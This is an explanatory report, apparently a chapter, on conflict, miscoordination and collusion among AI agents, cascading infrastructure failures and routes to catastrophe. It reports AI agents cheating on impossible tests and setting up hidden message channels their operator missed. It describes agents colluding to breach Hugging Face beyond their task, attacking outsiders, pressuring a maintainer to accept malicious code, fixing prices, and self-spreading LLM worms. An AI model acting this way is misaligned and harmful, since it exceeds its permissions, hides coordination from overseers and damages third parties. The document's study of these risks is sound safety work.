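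In another episode, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" and accused it of stealing credentials. Ash had wiped its own email setup to keep a secret for a researcher, and had then written about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The accuser, which belonged to a different operator, had misunderstood what Ash did. The accusation seems to have had no practical effect, and the post has since disappeared, but an agent with the power to block accounts might have acted on such a mistake.

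The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried several ways to get an agent to spread malicious instructions to others, and it refused each time. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, because they were looking for weaknesses and a single example was enough to establish one. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the setup ignored the software makers' security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent directly. The cases therefore show what can go wrong in a carelessly run system, and there may be many such systems.

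### Agents that get in each other's way

Miscoordination is easier to produce, and experiments have found a lot of it. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Whether this was miscoordination or conflict depends on the definition. If the system could have handled every job in turn, the agents' aims were compatible and they only needed a queueing rule. If there was too little capacity for everyone, Hammond and colleagues would probably call the result a conflict, because the agents wasted something they all wanted. No agent set out to harm another in either case. Anthropic proposes a forum where agents can agree on such rules, which would help most when there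 is enough capacity for every job.

Similarity between agents makes such collisions more likely. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once to build a computer game, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In later versions of the test, 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and 80 on Opus 4.6 proposed 980. Most were never merged, often because they clashed. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

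Groups of agents can also fail without any collision between them. Anthropic gave four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the ones they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the right choice depended on facts that only one of them had. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

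These results partly support Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will decline as AI improves. The newest models did best in both tests, but progress was uneven, and keeping out of each other's files will not help agents whose tasks depend on one another.

The harm in the reported cases was small. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two AI agents, Ash and Flux, to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents and used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), a modest amount for that period. The researchers set up this exchange deliberately after a false alarm. The agents' owner had mistaken a conversation between two agents for a runaway loop and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

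### Agents that join forces

In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The largest known case of collusion took place outside such games, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

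OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some discovered that they could leave messages in a store of software packages that they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

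The agents mainly hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the test was scored, and were not trying to harm the company. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and at about 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own code there. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task but reasoned that it would help their peers.

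By early on 12 July, the agents had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained several private database records and private code repositories. They had also taken over a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. METR's remit did not include the full extent of the breach, and its account does not describe an outage at Hugging Face or any physical harm.

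Much of the attack ended without anyone defending against it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. If the coordinators had kept running another day, the damage might have been considerably worse.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the package store, and the security investigation that followed dealt with a flaw that gave agents administrator access. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which also erased the messages agents had left there. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared this first message board without detecting it. Experiments resumed on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again within about a day.

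The agents sometimes had trouble working together. To manage shared files and programs, they posted notices such as "HOLD" and "VETO". One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, suspected recklessness or malice, and decided to change it back. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages.

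These disputes are among the few well-documented cases of friction between agents in a real incident. They resemble the start of a fight over control, with one agent undoing another's change and assuming bad intent. But the agents shared a goal, so most of the disputes were probably miscoordination that better rules could settle.

METR's account is the best available, but it has weaknesses. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's account of the transcripts was misleading. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR's counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable because it traced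 a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Its descriptions of what the agents were trying to do are less certain.

It is also unclear how far the behaviour would carry over to ordinary use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, and most had probably found the message board because they were already trying to cheat. The fact that 90% joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to such an invitation.

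OpenAI believes part of the cause was training agents to work under other agents, which may have made them too willing to accept tasks from strangers. If so, the same training could make turf wars less likely and collusion more likely. Developers would then need to teach agents whose instructions to accept, because making them more or less cooperative would trade one problem for the other.

How much the agents gained from cooperating is uncertain. METR thinks they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone, partly because some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. A team of 45 agents on Mythos Preview with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the vulnerabilities the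 team found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Anderson argues that coordination matters more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

### Other attacks on outsiders

A few weeks later, the UK government's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident of the same kind. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper in *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents being tested on two hacking challenges directed unsanctioned activity at real people and organisations. The institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts. None of the attacks succeeded, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

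The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which nearly always ended its turf wars in a truce. According to Anderson, it pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. A model can evidently make peace reliably with its copies and still attack outsiders, so a low rate of conflict among copies is not evidence that the model is safe in general.

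Gibson (2026), in *Google agents attack outside companies*, reports that a Google model under test breached three outside companies in May 2026, and that Google confirmed this only in September. Google had told the model to attack a fictional company. The incident shows that a hacking test can reach real targets, but it is not clear evidence of several agents working together.

There may be more collusion than the companies have found. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes how researchers from a group called Collusion discovered 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki that agents were using to communicate. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which does not prove that OpenAI ran them. Still, the discovery suggests that outsiders may notice such channels before the operator does.

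People can also organise agents for an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage, with one part of the system dividing the work among other Claude agents. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September, and reported that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The agents were doing what the people running them wanted, so stopping the attack meant stopping those people, whereas in the OpenAI case the operator wanted the attack to end and could switch the agents off.

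### Missing evidence of fights between operators

There seems to be no well-documented public case of agents from two operators attacking each other. The closest cases are one-sided. According to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026), an agent in the AI Security Institute's incident discovered that an AI assistant helped run the open-source project, and targeted that assistant as well. In another case, an agent from the security company CodeWall broke into Jack & Jill, a recruitment platform. It gave itself a voice so that it could talk to the platform's AI voice agents, and once posed as the US president. CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, said that nobody had expected it to try social manipulation on another AI system.

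The lack of cases is some evidence that serious conflicts between different operators' agents are still rare. The evidence would be stronger if such agents met often, but Anthropic describes systems where agents interact as independent peers as still in their infancy. By contrast, AI developers already run thousands of copies of their own models at once, which gives those copies many chances to collude and few reasons to fight. Most of the known incidents also began in hacking tests, where agents had the skills and instructions to attack something.

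Fights between agents may also be harder to recognise than attacks on outsiders. A company that finds an intruder in its servers has a reason to investigate and often to tell someone, but it may see no reason to do either when a setting keeps changing back. Even OpenAI, which ran all the agents and had an outage to investigate, missed the first message board. Two operators who each saw only one side of a conflict would find it harder to recognise, unless their logs recorded which agent had made each change and on whose behalf.

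## Tracing how a local conflict spreads into cascading failure

The harm a conflict between AI agents does to outsiders depends largely on what else relies on the system they are fighting over. If two agents crash a shared computing platform, a clinic that keeps a paper diary may lose only an hour, but hospitals that must use the platform to book follow-up appointments before discharging patients may run out of beds by evening. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in systems that depend on it. Investigators can work out much of a cascade's likely path in advance, although no large cascade is known to have begun with a fight between agents.

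### Following the dependencies

A trace starts with the system that the conflict directly affects, which may be larger than the resource the agents are competing for. If two agents are competing only for memory but their conflict restarts the whole platform, the investigator should list every service the platform supports, including ones that are easy to forget, such as logins, backups and alarms. The investigator should also note how long users can manage without each service.

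The next step is to ask what depends on each of those services, and to repeat the question for each dependent service until the remaining users can cope with the loss. Circular dependencies deserve particular attention. If the platform's engineers log in through a service that runs on the platform, the crash also locks out the people who could repair it.

The investigator then lists the automatic responses that each failure will set off, such as restarts, repeated requests, switches to backup systems and security shutdowns. Each response may be sensible on its own and still spread the failure. Finally, the investigator identifies the points where a person would have the authority, access and time to stop the failure before it spreads further.

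The table traces the platform conflict, with a pharmacy wholesaler added as another customer. The times are hypothetical.

| What fails | What relies on it | Automatic response | Who can interrupt, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | Clinic bookings, pharmacy orders | Restarts after every change of settings | Platform engineer, 10 minutes |
| Clinic bookings | Hospital discharges | Resends failed requests every second | Clinic manager with a paper diary, 30 minutes |
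| Pharmacy orders | Insulin deliveries to 40 shops | Switches to a backup platform, which it may overload | Wholesaler's duty manager, 2 hours |
| Hospital discharges | Free beds | Diverts ambulances when beds run out | Hospital director, 1 hour |

The engineer can prevent most of the later harm by freezing the platform's settings within ten minutes, without knowing which agent was at fault. The wholesaler's automatic switch is the most worrying entry because it could spread the failure to a platform the agents never touched.

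Real traces will have gaps because companies seldom know what their customers' customers rely on. Switching a service off for a few minutes at a quiet time can reveal dependencies missing from the trace.

### How many failures follow from one

A branching model estimates how far a failure will spread on average. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. On average, one failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can change the forecast greatly.

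When R is exactly 1, a cascade in this idealised model still dies out eventually, but the average total number of failures is infinite. Above 1, a cascade may never die out by itself, though many do. If R is 1.1 and failures strike independently, about four in five cascades that start from a single failure die out. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that cascade sizes then fall into two groups, small and very large. A run of small cascades therefore doesn't prove that R is below 1.

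Analysts can estimate R from an outage log. Suppose 10 initial failures led to 6 more, which led to 3, which led to 1. Earlier failures directly caused 10 of these 20, so R is about 0.5. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this kind of model to blackouts and assumes their R is below 1. Estimating R requires much less data than directly measuring how often cascades of each size occur.

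The model can also count different types of failure separately, which matters when a cascade crosses from one industry to another. Suppose each failure in a computing network causes, on average, 0.6 further computing failures and 0.5 power grid failures, and each grid failure causes 0.6 further grid failures and 0.5 computing failures. Someone who studied either network alone would find an R of 0.6 and expect a total of 2.5 failures. But each failure causes an average of 1.1 others across both networks, so the cascade may not stop.

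R is rarely constant in practice. It falls as people repair systems or as fewer systems remain for the cascade to reach, and it rises as spare capacity runs out. The model also leaves out which systems are connected to which.

### Networks that need each other

Two networks that depend on each other can collapse after a shock that either would survive alone. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of a power grid and the computer network that controls it. In their model, each power station is paired with one server, and each needs the other to work. A station or server keeps working only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some stations fail, their servers fail too, which breaks up the computer network and disables more stations.

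If each station or server has an average of four links within its own network, placed at random, a single network breaks up when fewer than 1/4 (25%) of its members survive the first shock. Two coupled networks break up when fewer than 2.4554/4 (about 61%) survive. Losing about 39% of the power stations at random is therefore enough to destroy both networks, whereas a single network could survive losing almost 75%.

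The coupled networks also collapse more abruptly than a single network, whose connected part shrinks gradually to nothing as the shock grows. In the coupled system, about 31% of the stations and servers still work after the largest shock it can survive, but practically none do if the shock is slightly larger. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which the damage almost levelled off for many rounds before the rest of the system failed, so operators can't take a levelling off as proof that the cascade is ending.

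Collapse becomes gradual again when fewer parts of each network depend on the other. In the simulations that Havlin and colleagues describe, the collapse was still abrupt when 80% of each network depended on the other, but not when 10% did. Giving some servers emergency power reduces this dependence, so it can make a sudden collapse less likely even if nobody can afford it for all of them.

The model behind the 61% threshold places links at random, gives every station exactly one server and allows no repairs, so the threshold is not a forecast for any real grid. It is more useful as a warning that testing two networks separately can make both look safer than they are.

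Failures can also spread because working parts take on the load of a failed one. Suppose three servers each carry 60 units of traffic and can handle up to 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 90 each, so they fail too. Motter and Lai show in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* that when a few parts carry much of the load, disabling one of those parts can bring down a large part of the network.

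The two remaining servers would have survived if someone had quickly dropped 30 of the 180 units, leaving 75 each. Motter's *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* finds that deliberately removing some parts of a network after the initial failure can drastically reduce the size of a cascade. It is difficult to choose which parts to remove and to remove them in time.

### What a fight between agents adds

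A conflict between agents can keep causing new initial failures, whereas an accident often causes only one. If two agents restart a platform 300 times and R is 0.5, the model predicts 600 failures, compared with 2 for a single restart. Repairs may not last, because an agent can mistake a restored setting for another hostile change. Responders may therefore have to stop the agents before repairs can help.

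Agents can also retaliate much faster than people can respond. At 30 requests a second, the pace of Anthropic's job-queue test, 18,000 requests would occur in the ten minutes a person might take to intervene.

Agents built on the same model add the risk of correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a component or a situation. Suppose 100 agents depend on a service, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing when the service does. R is then 0.5. If the agents fail independently, more than five fail together less than once in 50,000 outages. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, R is still 0.5, but all 100 fail in one outage out of 200. Anyone assessing the risk therefore needs to know how many systems could fail at once, as well as the average number that fail.

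Buying agents from different developers may help less than it seems, because agents with different models can share a flaw in the software around the model. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a widely used system for running agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of attempts across agents based on five different language models. Other agent frameworks commonly have related weaknesses, such as treating all text as equally trustworthy and acting on stored instructions without checking them.

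An agent could also start an attack that spreads without further help, such as a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they used could stop them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each target (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). It can run the model on machines it has captured, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for computing power.

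In 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8%, within seven days. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, other copies kept trying. On three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded, because the worm could read public information about those flaws.

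The conditions favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one planted flaw and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors instead of captured ones, so a real worm might spread more slowly. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the worm relied on a fairly small model from 2025, and most failed attacks were due to coding errors that better models would probably make less often.

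Although the worm was not fighting another AI system, an agent sent to disrupt a competitor could spread in the same way. Its operator could then no longer end the conflict by switching off the original agent, because the copies would keep operating.

Defensive agents may also cause damage by cutting off services to protect them. A bank's agent that suspects an intruder may block all outside connections, including those of shops waiting for card payments. If other banks use the same agent, they may all do this within seconds. Motter's result suggests that shutting down parts of a network can limit a cascade when those parts are chosen for their effect on the whole network. An agent that protects only its own operator has no reason to choose that way.

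### Cascades that have already happened

The following five events show how quickly failures spread through real networks, what stopped them and how much they cost, though none of the events was a fight between AI systems.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the closest parallel, because much of it was automated trading programs reacting to one another. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the trigger to one investor's program, which sold 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index within 20 minutes, regardless of price. The fall spread from futures to funds and individual shares. US shares briefly lost close to a trillion dollars but regained most of it the same afternoon, so the lasting loss fell mainly on people who traded at the worst prices.

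The exchange's automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm, after which prices stabilised. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The pause therefore worked without anyone identifying or stopping the program that started the trouble. Regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares, halting trading for five minutes if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

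In June 2017, attackers slipped destructive malware called NotPetya into an update of Ukrainian accounting software. It spread automatically through the internal networks of international companies and caused over $10 billion in damage, a figure that Guan and colleagues quote. A patch for one of the flaws it used had been available for months. The malware spread in hours, but the shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers.

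On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not receive a fix remotely, so staff had to repair them by hand over several days. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. This was mainly a correlated failure, because the machines crashed from the same fault instead of bringing each other down. The disruption then cascaded through the people and services that relied on those machines.

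The main sequence of the Iberian blackout on 28 April 2025 took 24 seconds. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Larger losses followed elsewhere 19 and 20 seconds later. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, but many had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection raised it further. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

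Grid operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but about 42% of its capacity was not connected, and they could not switch it on by hand quickly enough. An automatic system cut off some customers, but it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Its board chair said that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

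The blackout affected 60 million people and lasted between 6 and 24 hours, according to Pastucha (2025), in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. Trains stopped and airlines cancelled most flights. Estimates of Spain's economic loss vary by a factor of four:

- Spain's main business lobby expected a loss of €1.6 billion, as Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reported two days later.
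- The Spanish government gave a preliminary ceiling of €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).
- A bank's analysis of card payments and cash withdrawals, CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*, arrived at less than €400 million, because people made up over half of the missed spending within two days.

CaixaBank's estimate assumes that only household spending fell, so it leaves out losses such as the about 1,400 cars that a Volkswagen factory in Navarra failed to build. Early estimates, on the other hand, were made too early to include the rebound in spending.

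The death toll is also uncertain. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared the number of deaths with the number expected without a blackout, and estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of some very frail people by a few days.

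Flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, came close to causing a much larger cascade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024 but thought they were impossible to exploit. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to help turn them into working attacks. The finders and the PHP Foundation then spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October.

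Attackers had a small head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the public release. Operators took hundreds of websites offline, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). Many of these shutdowns were precautions, so the defensive response caused part of the disruption.

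Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the expected wave of mass hacks had not come, though millions of websites and servers remained unpatched. But Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, had a headline in early November saying that the exploit "ravages servers". Whittaker's account is more persuasive because it explains why the wave did not come. The largest hosts had already installed the fixes, and the flaws were hard to exploit. It is therefore fair to call the averted takeover of much of the web a near miss, but the shutdowns were actual harm. No reliable estimate of their cost seems to exist.

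### How much ordinary precautions help

These cases are probably exceptional, and diverse software, manual fallback and isolated networks probably stop most cascades. Failures that stay small rarely make the news, so a list of famous cascades cannot show how often failures spread. Even the Iberian blackout only briefly affected a small area of southern France and did not disturb the rest of Europe's grid. The CrowdStrike update did not crash Macs or Linux machines.

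Even imperfect precautions are worthwhile. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks the average cascade from ten failures to two. But the cases suggest that each precaution has limits that would matter in a conflict between agents.

Manual fallback is better at reducing the harm from a cascade than at stopping one. The collapse in Spain took 24 seconds, which was too fast for people to interrupt. An automatic five-second pause in trading interrupted the flash crash. Fallbacks can also fail or cause harm. When card payments stopped in Spain, some people could not find cash. Four of the eight reported deaths involved hazards from improvised power, heat or light, such as generator fumes and candle fires, according to Konstantinoudis and Riou.

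Diversity helps only if the systems differ in the part that fails. The Spanish generators that disconnected included wind, solar and other plants, but they all reacted to the same rise in voltage. Website owners could choose between WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, but all three relied on PHP (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). The Toronto worm spread among Linux servers, Windows machines and smaller connected devices because it could change its attack, although better defences might have stopped it.

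Isolation can be very effective when it is complete. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that managed access to Maersk's network. The servers kept copies of each other's data, but this didn't help because the malware could reach the copies too. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild the rest. But systems that look isolated may still share something, like the package store through which OpenAI's test agents communicated. Before relying on isolation to contain a conflict, an operator should check for shared stores, accounts and update services, and test whether the barrier holds against an agent that is trying to get around it.

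## Judging whether a conflict could become a catastrophe

The NotPetya malware caused over $10 billion in damage, but some definitions of catastrophe would exclude it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) borrows a looser definition, which requires only enormous losses from an event of low or unknown probability. The source of that definition places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, so it would not meet the first definition's threshold of a million deaths.

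None of the cascades in the previous section did lasting harm on either scale. To do so, a conflict between AI agents would have to last much longer, spread much further, or draw in people with weapons.

### Four routes to mass harm

A conflict between AI systems could most directly become a catastrophe by causing a long loss of power, water, payments or health care. The Iberian blackout lasted a day at most, and the highest estimate of Spain's loss was €1.6 billion. At that daily cost, it would have had to last about two months to cost $100 billion. Later days would probably cost more, because generators run out of fuel and shops run out of food, but an outage in one region would probably still have to last weeks to reach $100 billion.

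Engineers can normally restore a grid much sooner than that, unless the agents that broke it keep undoing the repairs. In that case, the harm would depend largely on whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

States could also turn a clash between their agents into a war. Suppose one state's agent is spying on a rival's power grid, and the rival's defensive agent retaliates by disabling the servers the intrusion came from. The fight blacks out a capital during a border crisis, and the leaders there have minutes to decide whether the other government ordered it. If war followed, most of the deaths would come from weapons that people chose to fire. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions. That makes the worst version of this scenario less likely, but leaders would still rely on what their agents reported.

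People may also suffer as bystanders when AI systems that no one controls fight each other. For example, two groups of self-copying agents competing for computing power might both seize a hospital's servers, without any interest in the patients. The agents need electricity and working networks, so they have some reason to leave them running. But this doesn't give them a reason to preserve the hospital's records, and they have less reason to leave a machine running when wrecking it would keep it from a rival.

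Finally, defensive measures may do more damage than the attack. This happened on a small scale when website owners took their sites offline to escape the PHP flaws. Mass harm would require many operators, or a government, to cut off essential services at once and keep them off.

### The argument about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue in detail that a conflict could become a catastrophe through states. They focus on military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations fully autonomously.

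Dubber and Lazar first consider whether AI agents could feasibly carry out a cyberattack. A common model divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal. In June 2025, they found AI tools that could handle every stage except the last, in which the agent must decide for itself what to do inside a network. In their example, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and learns from stolen documents that staff print the electoral rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

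Dubber and Lazar argue that states have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of mass disruption gives a state leverage. An agent could also serve as an automatic deterrent, like the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. This would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They expect an arms race in which states deploy agents before fully testing them.

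The last part of the argument is that a cyber agent could persist longer than a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel. The agent could copy itself around the world, divide its model among many machines and replace any parts it lost, so defenders would have to find every fragment to stop it.

The claim about feasibility has held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days inside Hugging Face's systems choosing their own next steps, and the Toronto worm generated a new attack for each target. But Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent, and none seems to have emerged since.

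The claim about incentives is harder to test, because states hide these programmes. A weapon that might spread into its owner's power grid is not very attractive, and a deterrent only works if adversaries know about it. Still, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, so a state may decide that an automatic deterrent is worth the risk.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- *The agents would be too brittle to work without supervision.* They reply that network traffic follows fixed formats, so it is easier to interpret than a battlefield. NotPetya and another worm, WannaCry, could not adapt at all, yet together they did more than $14 billion in damage.
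- *The agents would be too large to hide.* Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without timely detection, and an agent could keep full copies only on a few powerful machines.
- *States could ban them.* Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors would struggle to verify a ban because revealing a software flaw destroys its value to the attacker. Stolen code also spreads quickly.

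The reply about size is only partly convincing. Moving a model once is easier to hide than running it continuously, because running it takes processors and power that somebody has to pay for. Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model divided among distant machines would run slowly, though they regard this as an engineering problem. A ban that criminals ignored might still slow the well-funded states that are best able to build these agents.

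The argument is weakest in its step from persistence to catastrophe. The two worms caused $14 billion in damage, about a seventh of the $100 billion threshold, and most victims recovered. To cause a catastrophe, a military agent would have to keep essential services down while engineers isolated them, rebuilt them or ran them by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating critical networks from one another, keeping manual controls and storing vital records on paper. These precautions make it harder for a persistent agent to cause a catastrophe, and are worthwhile even if no state ever builds one.

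A military agent that attacks a water system comes into conflict with another AI system only once a defensive agent fights back. Two automatic deterrents could also set each other off, each treating the other's retaliation as a new attack. Dubber and Lazar do not analyse this case, but it may be more dangerous than a single rogue agent because leaders would have no time to find out what had happened.

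### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
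- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A review of 130 works found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate the cost, which was at least $30 billion in every case. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, and one is a large-scale war.

The fight over the shared platform would be a deviation. The attack on Hugging Face would probably be one too, judging by the damage known so far. If agents that nobody could stop caused a national blackout lasting weeks, that would be a bounded loss of control. A war started by such agents would also be a bounded loss of control, unless it ended in extinction.

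These degrees are too broad to serve as a severity scale. Bounded loss of control covers everything from a $2 billion outage to a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The taxonomy is supposed to separate severity from persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. An agent that nobody can remove but that does little damage is therefore hard to classify. A conflict may also be catastrophic without any loss of control, for example if two states order their agents to destroy each other's power grids.

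Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", a related idea that is more useful for spotting danger early. An AI system is in this state when it has, or could acquire, enough access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. A conflict between two agents could also trigger such a loss, even if neither malfunctioned. Anyone assessing agents that share a network should therefore check what each could reach if it began to treat the other as an enemy. Even in a minor dispute, an agent with administrator rights over a hospital's systems is more dangerous than one that can change only its own settings.

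### Why late containment costs so much

Suppose an agent starts on one machine and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. After a day it occupies four machines, which one company can disconnect. After five days it occupies 1,024, and after ten days about a million, in many countries. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of vulnerable machines, but a response that would have been enough on the first day might be useless by the tenth.

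Michael Vermeer, in a 2025 study for the American research organisation RAND, considered what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. The study examined three extreme options, none of which was sure to work:

- Governments could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics below. This would also damage power grids, and another nuclear state might mistake it for the start of an attack.
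- They could shut down the global internet. No single authority can do this, and a shutdown would cut off payments, deliveries and the responders' own communications.
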